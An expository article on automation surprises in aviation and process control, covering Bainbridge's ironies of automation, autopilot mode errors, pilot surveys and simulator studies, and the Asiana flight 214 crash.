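# Automation surprises: why people change how they work when a system is automated, and the joint cognitive systems account

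## What is left for people to do once a task is automated?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people once did or could never have done. Very little of it runs alone. Someone still sets the machine up, gives it targets, watches it and steps in when it fails. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment and how to design it to suit them, have examined this remaining work since at least the early 1950s. Much of their evidence comes from airline cockpits, and most of the rest from hospitals, industrial control rooms and cars.

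In *History and future of human-automation interaction*, Janssen, Donker and colleagues argue that people adopt different strategies for a task when a machine partly takes it over. They call it naive to expect that the person will simply have that much less to do, a belief that other writers have named the substitution myth. Their example is the car. A review of driver-assistance research that they cite found that drivers became more likely to do things unrelated to driving, which made them less aware of the road and worse at responding to alerts. A designer who automates steering and speed may hope that drivers will instead give their spare attention to the traffic.

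An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. A familiar example involves adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows the car behind other traffic. A driver sets it to 70 and, half an hour later, follows a lorry onto a slip road at 50. The lorry changes lane, and the car speeds up towards 70.

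### From doing to supervising

A plant operator who works by hand opens a valve, sees the temperature rise and closes the valve a little. After automation, the same operator types in a target temperature and a computer moves the valve. Engineers call this supervisory control. A person sets goals and gives instructions, a machine controls the process from moment to moment, and the person watches the result and intervenes if it goes wrong.

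In aviation, the pilot's role began to change with the first reliable autopilot, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989). The computerised "glass" cockpits of the 1980s took the change further. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the pilots of these aircraft as system managers who control the aircraft through instructions to the automation and step in only when the plan changes or something unforeseen happens. Their workload could go up or down. Earl Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reported that the new cockpits demanded less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring.

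Wiener also suspected that automation removes small slips but makes large blunders more likely. The evidence for more large blunders is weak, as Wiener conceded in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993). He and his colleagues had compared crews in simulators of two aircraft from the same family, the traditional DC-9 and the computerised MD-88, and found no statistically significant difference in how severe the crews' errors were.

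Supervisors need to know what state the machine is in, including its mode, which is the setting that determines how it behaves and what a given input does. With Caps Lock on, for example, a key that normally types a small letter types a capital. Supervisors also depend on their mental model, which is what a person believes about how a system works and uses to predict what it will do. Someone who turns a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster has the wrong mental model of most heating systems, because the boiler heats the room just as fast with a target of 20. Supervisors also have to judge when to let the machine work on its own. Over-reliance means using or trusting automation when that is unwarranted, as when a driver follows the satnav past a road-closed sign.

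A hidden change of mode in a simple device is mostly an annoyance. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) covers 37 accidents in aviation, other transport, process control and elsewhere, and a hidden mode change was a key cause of some of them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what people have to do when they supervise an automated system. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries, where an operator must take over from automatic control when conditions become abnormal. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her leading example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

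Designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators are left with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers may have thought little about. Usually, they have to monitor whether the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

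An operator who takes over from an automated system needs physical skill at the controls. This skill deteriorates without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. Bainbridge reports from earlier studies that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with a minimum of actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent months watching may therefore perform like a novice. He may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He discovers this when something has probably gone wrong with the process and he needs more skill than usual.

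Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it, as Bainbridge illustrates with school subjects they once passed exams in. People develop a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom theory is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

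Even an operator with recently practised skills and sound knowledge needs time to understand what a process is doing before taking control of it. Someone who controls a process by hand maintains a mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions about what to do next. Operators in manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build up this picture. An operator responding to an alarm in an automated plant doesn't have that time, and must either act on very little information or stop to check and think.

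People also have to monitor the automated system. Bainbridge notes that in vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Very little happens in a plant that is running well, so it needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Nor can a company hire unskilled people to do the monitoring. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent restatement of her case, explains that they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

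Bainbridge's most radical claim is that a person who monitors a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task." A computer can consider more factors than a person can, and can do so faster and by more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, human judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting them.

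That is not always true, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. A pilot can see on the altimeter that the aircraft has flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off, without redoing the computer's arithmetic. But this kind of check catches an error only after it has had an effect, and it fails when nobody can recognise a bad result by looking at it.

Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and the studies she reviews differ on whether automation helps operators. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but overall control in a busier cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots flying on autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. A third found that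 operators performed worse with computer help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where night-shift operators switched to manual control unless managers were present. Whatever their motive, they were deciding for themselves how to divide the work with the machine. She gives no further details, and one unnamed plant is weak evidence. She explains the behaviour in terms of skill. The job is bearable if operators know they can take over. Otherwise it is both very boring and very responsible, and gives them no chance to gain or keep the skills that the responsibility requires. A worker's skill is also a large part of his status, inside the plant and outside it.

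### How a crew instructs an airliner

Later research relies heavily on airliners, so their controls need a short description. This description follows Sarter and Woods's own simplified account and fits the generation of aircraft that most of the early studies used.

Pilots give instructions in two places. The mode control panel has knobs for setting a target speed, heading, altitude or vertical speed, and buttons for choosing the mode that will achieve it. The flight management system is the computer that stores the planned route and can steer the aircraft along it through the autopilot. Each pilot has a keyboard and a small screen for entering the route as a sequence of targets.

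When a controller tells the crew to turn to a new heading, the pilot dials the number into the panel and engages the "heading select" mode. The autopilot then turns the aircraft and holds that heading until someone changes the target or the mode. This suits the last-minute changes common near airports. On a long cruise, the crew would rather engage the two navigation modes, one lateral and one vertical, in which the flight management system follows the stored route target by target without further action from the pilots. There are many combinations between these modes and flying by hand, and the engines have their own automatic control, the autothrottle. The active mode also determines how the aircraft meets a target. In some modes, the autothrottle holds the selected speed by changing engine power. In others, the autopilot holds it by raising or lowering the nose, so the aircraft climbs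 or descends at whatever rate keeps the speed right.

Pilots find out which modes are active by reading the mode annunciations, short abbreviations on the same display that shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up. The annunciations also list armed modes, which will take effect once some condition holds. The map display shows the route, and the panel shows the targets. No single display shows all of this, so pilots must combine information from several.

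People must also keep track of which mode the system is in, because the mode can change without a new command. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off. It may also change mode to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. These are indirect mode changes, which the machine makes by its own logic, without an immediately preceding command to change.

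Pilots can also give an autopilot a command by mistake. Wiener reprints a pilot's report of an approach to Atlanta with the autopilot following the localizer, a radio beam that marks the line of the runway. The captain turned the heading knob to 340 degrees, to have a heading ready in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The knob was also a button, and he pushed it in just far enough to make the autopilot hold its present heading and ignore the beam. The autopilot's mode indication changed, but neither pilot noticed. The steering bar on the main display stayed centred because the aircraft was following the new command. The map, set to a 20-mile scale, was too coarse to show a slow drift to the right. The other pilot realised what had happened only when the aircraft failed to start descending towards the runway. By then the localizer needle was at the end of its scale, and a controller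 was telling them they were drifting into the approach path of the parallel runway. The crew flew back to the beam without further trouble.

### "What is it doing now?"

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Sarter and Woods credit Wiener with the three questions that pilots most often ask on a highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth, about how in the world the crew got into that mode. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) adds complaints such as "How do I stop this machine from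 doing this?"

FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, cited "aircrew folklore" that "what's it doing now?" had become the most common remark between pilots since glass cockpits arrived. Nobody seems to have counted how often pilots say it. Still, this is an odd question for professionals to ask about their own aircraft. A pilot flying by hand would rarely need to ask why the aircraft had begun to turn, because the pilot would have turned it.

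Manufacturers and airlines knew exactly what cockpit automation was meant to do and had assumed it would make pilots' tasks easier, Learmount wrote in an account of a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration. When shown evidence that crews and automation were working badly together, some designers told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed" and that the human behaviour was "erratic". That may be fair to an occasional crew, but it is a poor explanation when trained pilots keep asking the same few questions, or when a whole night shift reaches for the same switch. Why do people so often use automated systems differently from how the designers planned?

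## Why do trained pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing?

When a pilot asks what the aircraft is doing now, the autopilot is usually working as designed for its current mode, but the pilot expected it to do something else. Researchers have used surveys, training sessions and flight simulators to study where these wrong expectations come from.

### Mode errors and mode changes

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the mode that is active. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots enter two kinds of descent target in the same window. The number is a vertical speed in feet per minute in one mode and a flight path angle in degrees in the other. Targets of 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same in the window, but at 150 knots an angle of 2.5 degrees gives a descent of only about 660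 feet per minute. A pilot who wants that angle but has vertical speed mode active will descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. Mistaking the mode caused no harm until the user typed. An autopilot keeps acting long after the pilots have given it instructions. If they are wrong about its mode, they can get into trouble by doing nothing, because they don't realise they need to step in.

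Mode confusion means not knowing, or being wrong about, which mode is active or what it will do next. Indirect mode changes are a common cause. Suppose a pilot selects vertical speed mode and asks for a climb so steep that the aircraft starts to lose speed. Once the speed leaves its target range, the autopilot switches to "level change" mode, which keeps the speed safe but no longer holds the requested climb rate. The rate of climb can then change dramatically without either pilot touching anything. The only sign may be a few different letters among the mode annunciations. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one complaint from their conversations with pilots as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

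Pilots also have many modes to keep track of. The Boeing 737-300 had at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own behaviour. Mode changes are most likely during climb and descent, when the crew is already busy. Wiener called automation "clumsy" when it helps most in quiet periods and adds the most work in busy ones.

### A descent that never begins

737-300 pilots reported one surprise that occurs without anyone pressing a wrong button or the mode changing. An aircraft is cruising at, say, 33,000 feet in vertical navigation mode, following the route stored in the flight management system. The crew has programmed the descent, and the computer has calculated the top of descent, the point where it should begin.

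The altitude window on the mode control panel still shows 33,000 feet. The designers made the panel altitude a limit on any programmed climb or descent as a safeguard, so a pilot must dial in a lower altitude before the aircraft reaches the top of descent.

If both pilots forget, the aircraft flies past the point at 33,000 feet and slows down. Vertical navigation mode is still engaged and the programmed path is still in the computer, but the altitude on the panel overrides it. Some pilots told Sarter and Woods that they had been surprised because they did not realise this override existed. The displays did not help them much, because the altitude on the panel is in plain view but the targets in the flight management system may be on a page that nobody has open.

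In one incident, the descent failed to start because the crew had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the flight management system after a controller told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. By the time they worked this out, the aircraft had passed the point where it should have started down and had slowed from 280 to 190 knots. When they began the descent, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The speed rose to the maximum limit, and the rapid descent caused an air traffic control alert.

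### Three conditions for a surprise

Woods and Sarter concluded that automation surprises are most likely when an automated system acts without having just been given a command, the operator's mental model of the system has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Poor feedback and a poor mental model of the autopilot make each other worse. Pilots who cannot easily see what the autopilot is about to do must work it out from what they know about it. If what they know is wrong, the same poor displays give them little chance to find out. They can also avoid the parts they do not understand by keeping to a few familiar modes, and may do so for years until an unusual situation requires an unfamiliar one.

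Crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, as on the approach to Atlanta described earlier. That leaves them less time to recover. Most of these misunderstandings have no serious consequences, but a few have contributed to accidents.

The three conditions do not account for every surprise. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed pilots' incident reports and found many other triggers, including problems with sensors and other aircraft systems, the weather and dealings with air traffic control. In a large proportion of the events, the pilots had also acted inappropriately. For example, a pilot who enters the wrong number can be surprised by the result even if there was no indirect mode change.

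### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. They rated two statements adapted from Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 crews. About 67% agreed or strongly agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand.

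Sarter and Woods say that these ratings basically replicate Wiener's. That is fair for surprises, since about 55% of Wiener's pilots with more than a year on the 757 still experienced them. It is less fair for modes the pilots did not understand, for which his figure was only about 20%.

Pilots who had flown another computerised aircraft before the 737-300 seemed more at ease. Only 11% of them said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of those from traditional cockpits, but the experienced group had just 19 pilots. Ratings like these may also reflect general opinions about automation. *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft*, which partly repeated Wiener's survey at American Airlines, found that hands-on experience only slightly influenced pilots' attitudes, which were more closely related to a network of other beliefs.

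The pilots' descriptions of particular incidents are more informative. Sarter and Woods sorted them by theme, and vertical navigation produced the most reports. The table gives the main categories.

| What surprised or puzzled pilots | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 54 | The computer rejects an altitude restriction because the pilot used the wrong format |
| How vertical navigation calculates and follows a path | 38 | The aircraft does not start down at the top of descent |
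| Mode changes that nobody commanded | 28 | Vertical speed mode gives way to level change mode |
| Rarely used features | 14 | The pilot does not understand the function for arriving at a set time |
| Steering bars on the main display | 11 | The bars call for a needlessly abrupt change of pitch |
| Keeping track of active targets | 10 | The altitude on the panel overrides the programmed one |
| Too many ways to do one task | 10 | The pilot must learn several methods and choose between them |
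| Entries that do not carry over between pages | 9 | A pilot reduces the cruise speed, but the descent page keeps the old, higher speed, so the aircraft accelerates as it starts down |

Many of the data-entry problems arose because the airline's aircraft used three slightly different versions of the software, with different formats for the same instruction. The message "Invalid Entry" did not show which format was right. Standardising the software would have removed these problems without more training on modes.

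Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a memorable problem to report may have been the most likely to do so. The survey is good evidence that these problems occurred, and it identifies the parts of the system that caused them, but it cannot establish how often they occur per flight.

Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, over 15 simulator sessions. They saw much the same problems as in the survey. Almost all the crews' difficulties with basic tasks came in the earlier sessions. In the later sessions, their errors and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal take-off and climb, but be unable to work out what it would do if the crew abandoned the take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning that people can state a fact when asked but do not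 use it when they need it.

The training consisted largely of what Sarter and Woods call "recipes", sequences of steps for particular tasks. These get crews flying quickly but help little in situations the recipes don't cover.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

To test what pilots knew and how they used it, Sarter and Woods asked 20 of them to fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, and six were about to finish this part of their training on it. Each flew alone with an instructor, who played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers built the flight around problems from their earlier studies. Some tests required the pilot to act, and others were questions the researchers asked during quiet moments.

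Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but the unusual situations were much harder.

Just before take-off, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how to abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. But at that speed the autothrottle is still advancing the throttles towards take-off power, and it will push them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Above 64 knots, it stops moving them and the pilot can set them by hand. When the researchers asked about disconnecting the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised they had left it out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. Of the four who gave the right answer at once, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was simply standard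 procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

The pilots also had to say how they would leave approach mode after the autopilot had locked on to the radio beams that guide the aircraft down to the runway. They might need to do this quickly if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic. The three methods are to press the go-around buttons on the throttles, to switch off the autopilot and both flight directors (which drive the steering bars), and to retune a navigation radio. Only three pilots could name all of them.

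A pilot needs only one method that works, and 13 of the 20 named at least one. The other seven knew none. Seven of those 13 also named at least one method that does not work, such as pressing the approach button a second time. A pilot who starts with the wrong method loses time, and in this situation the aircraft may be close to a collision.

In another test, the researchers switched off the signal from the glideslope, the beam that marks the correct descent path. Its indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at that display, but the researchers did not time this precisely. They suggest that making something disappear is a poor way to tell people about a fault.

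Many pilots also could not predict what the displays would show. Only five knew the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available during a landing. Because pilots do not watch the mode annunciations continuously, they need to know when a change is due so that they can look at the right moment.

The pilots' actions at the controls are stronger evidence than their statements. Eight of the 20 engaged approach mode without first setting a lower altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start descending. This is nearly the same mistake as the missed top of descent, and five of the eight were experienced on the aircraft. On 11 occasions, pilots entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would use it. Pilots still in training made nine of these omissions. Sarter and Woods suggest that they were treating the autopilot like a human colleague, who would understand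 that they wanted to fly to the new altitude.

Twenty pilots are too few for precise percentages. Even if they had been a random sample, finding the autothrottle problem in 16 of them would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 58% to 92%. They were volunteers, and the airline's training department had approached some of them. Even so, the problem is very unlikely to have been rare among the airline's pilots.

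The questions have a different weakness, because the pilots answered them without actually abandoning a take-off. In a real one, a pilot might feel the throttles move forward under his hand and hold them back, as some argued afterwards. Sarter and Woods reply that a pilot who does not understand the autothrottle is unlikely to anticipate the need to do this. Both may be right, and the experiment cannot settle it, because the pilots answered without feeling the throttles move or being under the pressure of a real take-off.

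Questioning pilots can also make them seem more aware than they are, because a question can remind them of something they would not have thought of on their own. The three pilots who remembered the autothrottle only when asked about it are an example. Sarter and Woods raise this problem with another research method, which freezes a simulation and quizzes the pilot about the situation.

Some participants had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If this is common, surveys will underestimate the problem, because pilots cannot report misunderstandings they have not discovered.

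### Choosing a mode

The same study compared the modes that experienced pilots and pilots still in training chose for three tasks. For each task, they could use either a simpler mode on the panel or the flight management computer.

| Task | Experienced pilots (14) | Pilots in training (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Join a course soon after take-off | 93% used the panel | 83% used the computer |
| Climb to 5,000 feet with a speed limit | 79% used the panel | All used the panel |
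| Descend unexpectedly from 29,000 feet because of traffic | 79% used the computer | 83% used the panel |

Near the ground, the experienced pilots mostly used the panel, which is quick and lets them keep their heads up. At 29,000 feet, they explained, they had time to type. Changing the programmed descent also spared them from switching between modes and keeping track of which targets were active.

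Sarter and Woods write that the pilots in training tended to choose the highest level of automation whatever the context, but in their own figures the trainees preferred the computer for only one of the three tasks. They may have avoided it for the descent from 29,000 feet because five of the six could not describe how to program such a descent, while all 14 experienced pilots could. Even so, most trainees chose the computer to join the course after take-off, and all six then had difficulty using it because they did not realise that they had to create an extra point on the route for the aircraft to fly towards. Each of the six trainees accounts for 17 percentage points, so the comparison shows little about newcomers in general.

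Experienced pilots' preference for the panel when flying near the ground fits the earlier survey and training sessions. In those, pilots described the panel and the flight management computer as two separate systems, and "escaped" to the panel when the computer became too complicated or time was short. The engineers considered them one system. The pilots' division makes practical sense because the two behave so differently, but it can also lead them to forget that a number on the panel can stop the computer's descent.

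### Newer aircraft and eye tracking

These studies all concerned early computerised cockpits. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) examined whether the problem persisted in a more advanced aircraft, the Airbus A320. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises and then ran an experiment in a full simulator. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to step in too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They suggest this may be because the A320's systems do more on their own and are more closely linked to one another.

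Pilots might miss mode changes because they do not look at the annunciations. To examine this, Sarter and two colleagues tracked where twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour simulator scenario, in a study published in 2007. They also tested the pilots' mental models. The pilots did not always detect automatic mode changes, or understand the ones they did detect.

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this study as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee that a pilot is aware of it or understands it. A pilot can also be aware of information without looking directly at it. Eye tracking is therefore better at showing that a pilot looked at an annunciation than that he noticed or understood it. Training pilots to look more often will not help those who see the correct annunciation but do not understand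 its implications.

An airliner also has two pilots, and one may notice what the other misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, points out that most research has examined individual pilots while they flew the aircraft, and very little has examined crews. He tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. In Sarter and Woods's study, an instructor running the test sat beside each of the 20 pilots, so the results cannot show how many mistakes an ordinary colleague would have caught.

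### Explaining a surprise on paper

A larger 2017 study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, tested pilots' mental models directly. The researchers gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of incidents in which the automation worked properly but surprised the crew, and asked each pilot to explain three of the five incidents. They analysed 178 of the questionnaires and discarded the rest as too unclear or incomplete.

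The results varied widely between incidents. In the easiest, about 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. A controller had given the crew a sharp turn towards the localizer beam, and the aircraft flew through it and came back from the other side. A pilot could make this sort of mistake flying by hand, since any aircraft that approaches the beam too fast and at too steep an angle will overshoot.

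About half the pilots could explain two incidents that have no equivalent in manual flying. In one, a pilot tried to turn away from a hill just after take-off, but the aircraft went straight ahead because the autopilot does not accept turns below a certain altitude. Most aircraft neither display that altitude nor let the crew change it. In the other, a controller changed the crew's target altitude just as the autopilot began to level off at the old one. The autopilot, already in "altitude capture" mode, did not respond to the new target, and the aircraft kept climbing.

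The hardest incidents depended on calculations inside the flight management computer. Only 29% could explain why an aircraft had ignored a correctly entered change of runway. The change can leave a gap in the stored route, and the aircraft then carries on along its last heading. Only 21% could explain why an aircraft had missed the altitude restrictions in a properly programmed descent. (The abstract gives the range of correct answers as 19% to 86%, but these appear to be numbers of pilots, taken from the results table and printed as percentages.)

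Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understand automation less well as it becomes more complex. Their results fit that conclusion, but the study covered only five incidents, and they ranked the incidents by complexity when discussing the results. Some pilots may also have failed to explain equipment because they had never used it; the questionnaire warned them that an incident might not apply to the type of aircraft they flew. The pilots had no cockpit displays to consult either.

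Experience did not seem to help pilots explain the incidents. The captains had flown an average of 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418, but neither rank, flying hours nor the source of their automation training predicted how well they did. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, experienced pilots did clearly better on three of the tasks, but those mostly tested how to get the system to do something, which pilots practise on every flight. They get much less practice at explaining why it did something else.

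## How often do automation surprises happen, and how do some become accidents?

Simulator studies show what pilots misunderstand about an autopilot, but not how often it surprises them on ordinary flights. For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten of these surprises led to an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong altitude or speed that reduces the margin of safety. They estimated that a pilot has an event serious enough to report once every one to three years.

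A second paper on the same survey, De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), gives about one reportable event every three years. This is roughly consistent with three surprises a year, one in ten of which leads to an undesired state. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in 110 flights.

### What the survey counts

De Boer and his colleagues recruited pilots through their union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. They used a questionnaire to ask about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so even minor surprises counted. One pilot described an aircraft that turned back towards the start of an approach because the crew had just programmed a new one. He knew why it had happened, and was surprised only for a fraction of a second.

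Pilots were asked for their latest surprise rather than their worst, which should keep dramatic stories from dominating the answers. But people forget trivial events sooner than alarming ones. If the pilots had forgotten some minor surprises, the true rate is higher than three a year and the share with bad consequences is lower than one in ten. However, pilots who had a surprise to report may have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire, which would make the estimated rate too high.

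Like any survey, this one also leaves out misunderstandings that pilots never discovered, and incident reports may have the same problem. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, quotes a 1996 US Federal Aviation Administration review that found lack of mode awareness was a factor in 6% of incident reports, fewer than might have been expected.

One of the 180 pilots who described a surprise reported damage to the aircraft. With so few cases, the true share could be from almost nothing to about 3%.

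A later survey in Brazil, inspired by the Dutch one, produced a similar figure. In *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022), 145 pilots reported an average of two mode confusions a year. Mode confusion is only one source of surprise, so we would expect a lower number than in the Netherlands. In both countries, less experienced pilots reported more trouble, although flying hours had not helped the pilots in Mauro and colleagues' study explain surprises on paper.

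Incident reports are less reassuring than the surveys. Trippe and Mauro found 234 automation surprises among reports that US airline crews filed with a voluntary safety reporting system in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20% of cases. When the aircraft had strayed off course, controllers noticed first in 63% of cases. By contrast, none of the Dutch pilots said that a controller had discovered their latest surprise.

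The surveys and the reports probably differ because they collect different events. Pilots have much more reason to file a report after a controller tells them the aircraft is in the wrong place than after a moment's puzzlement. The reports are therefore better evidence about serious surprises, while the surveys are better evidence about how common surprises are.

### From a common mistake to a rare accident

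Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. The wide end is simulator studies, in which researchers see many problems between crews and automation. The middle is ordinary flights, where the same problems occur occasionally and usually do no harm. The narrow end is the few near misses and accidents that these problems contributed to.

The same mode error can lead to an incident or an accident. Gawron lists 26 accidents and incidents involving automation, including three in which Airbus A320 crews apparently confused a descent angle with a vertical speed, an error described in the previous section. At Gatwick in 1988, an aircraft almost landed three miles short of the runway. At San Diego in 1990, the pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error after descending well below the correct path. At Strasbourg in 1992, the crew seems to have selected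 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed.

The funnel suggests that an airline can learn about its next accident from harmless events. It cannot be used to calculate the odds that a mistake will end in an accident, because researchers design simulator flights to provoke problems, so the number of problems in them cannot be compared directly with the number on ordinary flights.

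Woods and Sarter call one route through the funnel the "going sour" accident, which Woods and others first described in operating theatres. It starts with a seemingly minor event that the crew could recover from. The people and the automation then make a series of small errors, omissions and misjudgements, each making the situation worse, even if no equipment fails. Woods and Sarter say that some crashes classed as "controlled flight into terrain" would be better described as "managed flight into terrain", because the automation was flying and the crew was supervising it.

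Their test for such cases is whether reviewers say afterwards that all the necessary data was available and ask why nobody put it together. Almost any accident would pass this test, because hindsight makes the important clue obvious. The gradual build-up is a more useful sign, because investigators can check it against flight recorder data.

Crew members tend to have more to monitor, communicate and work out as trouble grows or events speed up, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. If they also have to reprogram a machine or find out what it is doing, that work comes when they are already busiest. Wiener called automation with this problem "clumsy".

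Trippe and Mauro's reports fit this principle. About 55% of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, and only 13% in cruise. In 140 cases, pilots' errors in operating the automation led to the surprise, and in about half of those the pilots were trying to comply with an air traffic control instruction. But an approach also involves more mode changes and new targets than cruise does, so it would produce more surprises even if crews were no busier.

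### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The times and speeds given here come from extracts of that report reprinted in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*.

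The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. The pilot monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. The weather was clear, but the glideslope beam was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually, helped by coloured lights beside the runway. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by one of its investigators, the pilot flying had never done this outside a simulator and felt stressed about it.

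The trouble began with a routine instruction to slow to 180 knots. When the pilot selected the lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, and the rate of descent fell to about 300 feet per minute. He then chose descent rates that were too low to get back to the correct path. About five miles from the runway, the aircraft was still about 400 feet too high. Around this time, he set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height to which the aircraft should climb if the crew abandoned the landing.

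To descend faster, the pilot selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude in the window. The aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, below that altitude, so the autothrottle added power and the autopilot began to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to "hold" mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are.

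In flight level change mode, the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. With the autopilot off and the autothrottle in hold mode, no automatic system was controlling the speed. The display had also shown the autothrottle in hold mode a few minutes earlier, at 6,300 feet, but the autopilot was on then and was controlling the speed.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened |
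|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 | 169 | The pilot disconnects the autopilot; four seconds later, the autothrottle changes to hold |
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 | 165 | The pilot selects a target speed of 137 knots |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is 243 feet too high and descending at 1,500 feet per minute |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | The speed is on target, but the engines are at idle |
| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | Four red runway lights show that the aircraft is far too low |
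| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | A low-speed alert sounds |
| 11:27:43 | About 90 | 110 | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 11:27:46 | 39 | 103 | The stall warning activates |

At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but only momentarily, because it was still slowing down. It was also descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon an approach like this. But crews continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to a landing, according to an NTSB figure quoted in *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014).

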